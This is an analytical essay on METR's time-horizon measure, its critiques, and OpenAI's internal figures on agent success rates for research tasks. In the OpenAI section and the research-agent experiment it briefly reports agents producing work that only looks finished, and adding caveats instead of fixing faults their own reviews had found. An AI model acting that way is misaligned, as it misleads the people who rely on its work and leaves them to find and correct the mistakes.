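A one-hour cybersecurity task can therefore be harder than a one-hour data-processing task. The model also gives six failures on one task less weight as evidence about an AI system than six failures on different tasks, because repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same result.

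Human time predicted difficulty well across the whole suite. But the spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was typically only slightly harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one. Outside this range, the spline was close to METR's straight line.

Nguyen and Fithian do not establish why the curve is flat there. On short tasks, METR's baseliners spent a large share of their time reading instructions and submitting answers, which may partly explain it. Differences in that overhead would change a task's human time without making the task harder for an AI system.

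### Tests on held-out tasks

A flexible curve nearly always fits existing data better than a straight line, even if its extra bends only fit noise. Nguyen and Fithian therefore divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. They repeated this until they had predicted the results in every group.

They compared their models with the shared-steepness curve that had done best in Barry's tests. They used four scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, making 12 measures. One was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the prediction is 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 when the agent succeeds and 0.64 when it fails, so a lower score is better. Two of the other scores directly tested the 50%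 and 80% horizons.

Both new models did better than the shared-steepness curve on all 12 measures. The gains came mostly from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the straight line fits worst. For most individual systems, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves were almost the same, so the latest horizons barely change.

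The new models predicted success on METR's kind of task slightly better in these tests, but this does not show that the tasks represent real work. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly assume that they do, and that METR measured human time well enough.

### Why equal multiples can be unequal gains

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. If 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder than 3-minute tasks, the first rise is much easier to achieve.

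As an illustration, suppose that the difficulty of a typical task is 0 at 3 minutes, 0.3 at 30 minutes and 2 at five hours. These numbers are hypothetical, but they have a flat stretch like the one in the data. The Rasch formula then gives these success rates:

| AI system | Ability | 50% horizon | 3-minute tasks | 30-minute tasks | 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 minutes | 50% | 43% | 12% |
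| B | 0.3 | 30 minutes | 57% | 50% | 15% |
| C | 2 | 5 hours | 88% | 85% | 50% |

B's horizon is ten times as long as A's, and C's is ten times as long as B's. But B is only slightly better than A at everything, while C is far better than B. Someone who looked only at the horizons would think the two improvements were equally large.

This problem affects METR's published horizons less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the AI systems' ability scores without converting them into minutes, and stretched and shifted the scale to fit METR's chart. The scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model did.

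The reason is that an agent's ability score depends on its results on every task. The flat stretch covers only part of the range, so a straight line fits the whole suite well enough to estimate ability accurately. The error arises because METR's method also uses the straight line to convert ability into minutes, while an accurate conversion would use the spline. METR's chart is therefore a good record of how ability has grown, but if it gives an agent a horizon of 10 minutes, the agent's actual success rate on 10-minute tasks may not be 50%.

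The straight line may also fit longer tasks poorly. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the analysis cannot show whether a 200-hour task is much harder for an AI system than a 100-hour one. Horizons could grow very quickly with little improvement in ability if difficulty levels off, while real improvement could look like stagnation if difficulty rises steeply. It would be useful to run the same kind of analysis on METR's November 2026 task set, which includes much longer tasks.

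### Horizons in other fields

METR's tasks come mostly from software and research. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) compared results from nine existing benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks did not have timed human attempts for every task, so METR often estimated human times from sources such as demonstrations or the time allowed in an exam. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed that AI models' success rates fell as tasks got longer about as steeply as they did on its own tasks.

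| Kind of task | 50% horizon in early to mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

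The similar growth rates are good evidence that METR's trend is not limited to its own tasks. The much shorter horizons for computer use also confirm that a horizon in one field cannot be applied to another. Poor mouse control may explain much of that difference. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent that could plan two hours of work might still have failed a two-minute task because it clicked in the wrong place. These results are more than a year old, and horizons for computer use may now be very different.

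Video length barely predicted whether models answered questions about the video correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although no video was nearly that long. METR tested whether long irrelevant stretches explained the weak relationship by running GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions annotated with the relevant parts of each video. The length of the relevant parts also made little or no difference.

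METR suspects instead that a longer video does not add steps to answering a question about it. A question about an hour-long film may depend on only two or three moments. A person with a video player could also skip to those moments, so a video's length is a poor measure of how long a person would need. METR's rule was to leave out a benchmark if the odds of failure rose by less than 28% with each doubling of task length for more than half of the models. On METR's own tasks, the odds typically rise by about 80%.

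SWE-Lancer's results are harder to explain. The benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices, and a job's price should roughly reflect how long it takes a person. But o1's success rate had no significant relationship with price. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa wrote in a note for METR that he still did not know why. Prices may be a poor guide to working time, or human time may predict AI success less well on ordinary freelance jobs than on METR's tasks.

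### Text tasks from many occupations

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested the relationship on a much broader set of tasks. They took descriptions of more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and had 41 language models write responses to realistic examples of these tasks. People with experience of the work rated each response from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept it without changes. They also reported how long the task would take a person.

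Success hardly depended on task length. Compared with a task at the average success rate of 60%, a task ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. On a typical curve for METR's tasks (b = 0.8), the same increase in length would lower the success rate from 60% to about 19%. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between length and success in roughly half of the occupational groups.

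On such a flat curve, a small improvement in success changes the horizon a lot. The curve for all models combined crosses 50% at about 100 hours, although most tasks took between one and ten hours. If success rose by five percentage points at every task length, this horizon would become more than five times as long, whereas a horizon on METR's tasks would lengthen by about 30%.

The doubling time is equally hard to interpret. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% to 70%. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months and, from the same data, that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Both figures describe the same steady improvement, though the first sounds much faster. For these tasks, the success rate is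 more informative than the horizon.

Mertens and colleagues suggest that the steepness of the curve reflects how many steps depend on earlier ones. In a long programming task, an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. A long report might consist of sections that a model can write separately, so a longer report takes more work but adds few new ways to fail.

The way Mertens and colleagues measured time and success may also have flattened the curve. Their raters estimated times instead of measuring them, and random errors in those estimates would weaken any relationship with success. A rater might also miss a mistake in a long document that a test would catch in a long program. The study included only tasks for which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would reduce the time needed by at least 10%, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. How much of the difference from METR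 comes from the work itself is therefore unclear. But these problems would have to be very large to make a curve as steep as METR's look this flat.

### Objections to the human times

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were too few and too unrepresentative. METR recruited the HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and Witkin estimates that each task had only about three successful attempts. He concludes that these times cannot be generalized to software engineers as a whole.

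He is right that they do not describe the average engineer. In his January note, Kwa acknowledged that the baseliners were skilled professionals and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. But timing a different group of people would mostly change how long the horizons are, not how fast they grow. If everyone were twice as fast, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving o1's horizon would delay a one-month horizon by only about seven months, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by almost five years.

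Witkin also objects that METR paid baseliners by the hour, which rewarded them for working slowly. METR did offer bonuses for success and speed. By Witkin's account, the fastest successful person received a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. If people averaged four hours at $80 an hour, the bonus would be $320, so someone who took an extra hour would earn $80 more but might lose the bonus. Someone with no hope of being the fastest would have less reason to hurry. Slow work makes tasks look longer, but METR also left out failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

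Errors that grow with task length are a more serious problem, as the SWE-bench comparison showed. Kwa argues that they would not greatly change the long-term doubling time, because METR's longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If METR overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the true range would be about 12 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 8% longer.

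The argument is weaker for recent growth, which covers fewer doublings and depends on the longest tasks. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this concern. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could make METR misjudge how much growth sped up in 2025.

### Objections to the tasks

Witkin's other main objection is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. He points out that no model in METR's original results succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and suggests that METR should have made this its main finding. METR answers with the comparison described earlier, in which success rates rose equally fast on messier and tidier tasks. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, which partly explains the low scores. The 30% figure covers models up to early 2025, and later agents have completed most of the suite. But even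 the messiest tasks have clear instructions and a program that scores them, so Witkin's concern that they differ from ordinary work still applies.

He also warns that models may have learned some of the answers. About a third of the full HCAST collection has public solutions, and he found a similar share among the task families he could match to METR's original suite. Barry's comparison partly eases this concern, because using only private tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by less than 10%. But Barry removed only 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in the newer suite, and some that remained may have public solutions by Witkin's definition, such as old cybersecurity exercises with solutions posted elsewhere.

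Even a private task can resemble public ones. METR has published short descriptions of the HCAST tasks, so a company could train a model on similar problems without seeing the tasks themselves. Kwa notes that companies can use any automatically scored task for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating ability on real work, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' own training problems, and he considers this hard to do.

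In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis object to using human time as the scale. How long people take to answer a question depends on its length, their knowledge and the tools they have, so they think GPT-4's four-minute horizon is arbitrary. Another reasonable selection of tasks might have given 30 seconds or 20 minutes. They also ask where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" for years.

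The objection to the exact figure is sound, since one version of GPT-4 lost more than half of its horizon when METR revised its suite in January 2026. But the scale can still be used to compare models even if the choice of tasks is arbitrary, because a harder selection would lower all of their horizons. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis supports this, as its ability scores show almost the same growth without assuming any fixed relationship with human time. The songwriting example is more convincing as a reason to limit the measure to fields where human time predicts success.

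Marcus also doubted that a trend in software would apply elsewhere. A reader commenting on Witkin's Transformer article cited METR's comparison of nine benchmarks as evidence against this view. Witkin replied that many of those benchmarks also rely on guessed times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies train their models for all of them. In his view, METR's chart shows that AI is improving at software engineering, which everyone already knew, but doesn't reliably show how fast.

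That goes too far. Shared errors could distort the nine growth rates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent measurements would be. But the errors Witkin describes would have to grow enormously from one model to the next to produce a 250-fold rise in METR's horizons in three years. They could more easily explain the difference between a doubling time of four months and one of six.

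METR enlarged its suite twice in 2026, which partly addressed another common complaint, that it had too few long tasks. But human time is harder to interpret for longer tasks. Kwa points out that METR's original tasks were all self-contained, whereas people usually work together on projects that last for months. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI system could do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do it alone. Kwa thinks neither interpretation is right, because METR's tasks involved no continuing exchange with a person.

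## Success rates on real work

On METR's newest tasks, the best agents have a 50% horizon of about a working week. OpenAI's figures for its own work are much lower. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's researchers had given agents these tasks in the course of their jobs, and nobody had designed them as a test.

### OpenAI's record of its own research

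OpenAI published the figures on 18 November, in an update to a report from September. The figures include only tasks that an agent completed without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The rates below for technical questions and for building environments come from an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

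| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models and delivering their answers) | 25% |

The highest and lowest rates cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

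Monitoring tasks may have a high success rate partly because task length is measured by how long a person takes. A person who watches a training run for three hours spends much of that time waiting, so a longer run may add few new ways for an agent to fail.

### How OpenAI estimated time and success

The human times are estimates, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. For the September report, OpenAI judged success with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorted researchers' sessions by outcome. OpenAI used only tasks whose outcome it could determine, and left out chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 people.

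Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can raise or lower the measured success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and 40 succeed, 40 fail and 20 have no clear outcome. The success rate without the unclear tasks is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the new rates are not directly comparable with those from September. An AI judge could also accept work that only looks finished. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents do produce such work, and that people spend considerable effort correcting the mistakes in it.

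All of this data comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot inspect the sessions. The company sells coding agents and has announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it has reasons to want high numbers. But it also published unflattering results, including a failure rate above 50% on half a day's work, and its November report includes the kinds of work that agents do badly.

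In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the definition doesn't require the agent to usually succeed or to work without help.

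### Changes in what researchers delegate

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI itself warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the doubling from 23% to 46% does not mean that agents became twice as good at the same tasks.

Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of work, and agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If those rates stay constant but monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%, even though the agents have not improved.

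Some evidence points to such a shift. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by kind of work and found that in January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds with the highest success rates. But researchers were also giving the agents higher-level work, which probably lowered the rate. OpenAI would get a clearer answer by rerunning a sample of March's tasks with October's models.

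### Why the rates are lower than on benchmarks

METR checks that its tasks are possible, but a researcher at OpenAI may ask an agent to fix a fault that can't be fixed, or to run an experiment with a broken tool. These requests lower the success rate at work. But researchers also choose what to delegate, and the rate rises when they do the tasks they expect an agent to fail themselves.

Missing context probably matters more, because an agent, like a person new to a project, has to find out what the project's own researchers already know. METR's human times are for such newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on issues in METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, a three-hour task on OpenAI's scale could be a task of 15 hours or more on METR's.

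Goals at work are often less clear, too. Lee points out that real tasks connect to other tasks and people, that the aim may change partway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors supplied the questions, then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

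The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day. When their own AI-written reviews found many of the faults the experts later raised, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both stopped with more than half their budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But an automatic scorer would have had trouble detecting most of these faults.

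The standard of success also differs, because a researcher needs a result they can use, not just one that passes an automated check. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about seven times shorter when its code was judged by maintainers, who were stricter than the automated grader.

Finally, a person can intervene while an agent is doing real work, which doesn't happen in a benchmark. OpenAI found in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. A researcher may be very satisfied with an agent that does six hours' work with one correction, but that task does not count as an unaided success. A task also doesn't count if an impatient researcher interrupted an agent that would have recovered by itself.

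### Naam's argument about the level

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google that benchmark horizons badly mislead people about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He reached the OpenAI figure after adjusting it upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

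For comparison, he converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style 80% horizons. The results are about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times its figure, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times its figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

Naam correctly compares figures at the same reliability level. His essay also includes Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours, but without a success rate, so it can't be properly compared with the 16-minute figure.

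The models being compared match less closely. A converted index score describes one model, while OpenAI's rates cover whatever models its researchers were using. That mix may have been changing, since EconoTimes lists a move to more expensive models among OpenAI's possible reasons for higher spending in October. The nine-hour figure is also a projection. Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of four hours is 15 times OpenAI's figure, though that model comes from another company.

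METR's logistic formula offers a rough check at other reliability levels. Suppose that a typical task takes 2.8 hours in OpenAI's shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one, the geometric middle of each. A curve through the two success rates then gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

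The 80% figure for October matches Naam's partly by coincidence, because he adjusted OpenAI's rates and this calculation uses them unadjusted. At the 50% level, the figure is 40 hours, or a working week, on METR's tasks, about 18 times the 2.2 hours at OpenAI.

The gap is large at both levels, and Naam is right that nobody should read a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's work. He accepts that METR's charts may still be correct about its own benchmark tasks. He also accepts that an expert's familiarity with the work could account for as much as a factor of ten. A stricter standard of success could explain the remaining factor of three or four on its own.

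### Naam's argument about growth

The difference in level would matter less if workplace horizons grew at the same rate as METR's. If both doubled every 3.6 months, the rate given in reports of METR's latest results, a 33-fold difference would put workplace horizons about 18 months behind, and forecasts based on METR's chart would be early by that much. If workplace horizons grow more slowly, the gap will widen.

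Naam believes it is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Google's chart covers only one period, so his claim is based only on OpenAI's data.

The rough calculation above supports him at 80% but much less at 50%. The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold between March and October, which implies a doubling time of about five months, not far from METR's. The 80% horizon hardly moved because success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. On METR's own tasks, the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

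These doubling times are fragile because each curve has only two points and the 80% horizon is well below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data. OpenAI's rates for shorter tasks would be a better guide. Changes in the mix of tasks could also have produced or hidden some of the growth. Still, the 80% horizon matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it, so Naam's conclusion is the relevant one for them.

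A benchmark is better suited to measuring growth than OpenAI's records are, because every model attempts the same tasks under the same conditions and evaluators can repeat each attempt. OpenAI's records show things that METR's suite cannot, such as which jobs people trust to an agent, how often they have to intervene, and how much they value it. The company asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. Because the choice was hypothetical, the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm for the agents than of their value.

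### METR's trial of experienced developers

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent saves time, because people also spend time writing instructions, checking results and repairing failures. In 2025, METR tested whether AI saves time in a randomised trial of experienced open-source developers. Randomly choosing the tasks on which developers may use AI should make the tasks done with and without it equally hard on average. The trial found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed the developers down.

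METR repeated the study with newer models and published an update in February 2026. The new data suggest that AI now makes developers materially faster, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But METR no longer considers the method reliable, for two reasons.

First, some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it by hand. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks and AI halves the time on five of them. The true saving is 25%. If the developer leaves out four of those five, the study includes six tasks, only one of which gets faster, and measures a saving of 8%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

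The second is that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. A developer might take two hours on each of two tasks when doing them one after the other, but finish both in three hours when doing them side by side. That saves an hour, but a study that times each task would record each as taking an hour longer.

The two results therefore do not reliably measure how much AI's effect on developers changed between early 2025 and early 2026. METR is exploring other methods, including automated analysis of agents' transcripts. That would avoid people withholding tasks, but its accuracy would depend on how well the software can estimate from a transcript how long the task would have taken a person.

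### More code and faster progress

Even a reliable speed-up on individual tasks would not show how much sooner a project is finished. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, combine it with other work and release it. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and agents make that part three times as fast, the project takes 73% as long as before. A team could complete about 36% more projects in the same time.

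OpenAI similarly says of its own research that as agents take over some tasks, the ones hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limit progress. It therefore treats the amount of code its teams write as easy to count but hard to interpret. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

Agents at OpenAI now run for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that running time measures activity and gives little information about quality. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and of agents' poor research judgment.

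An elevenfold increase in agents' working time has not produced anything close to an elevenfold increase in the rate of progress. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's own figure for leading models is 14 points a year since late 2024. TechRadar cautions that the two versions combine different benchmarks, so even this small difference may not be real.

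The evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR estimates that Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Naam's summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas instead find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the recent speed-up, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative.
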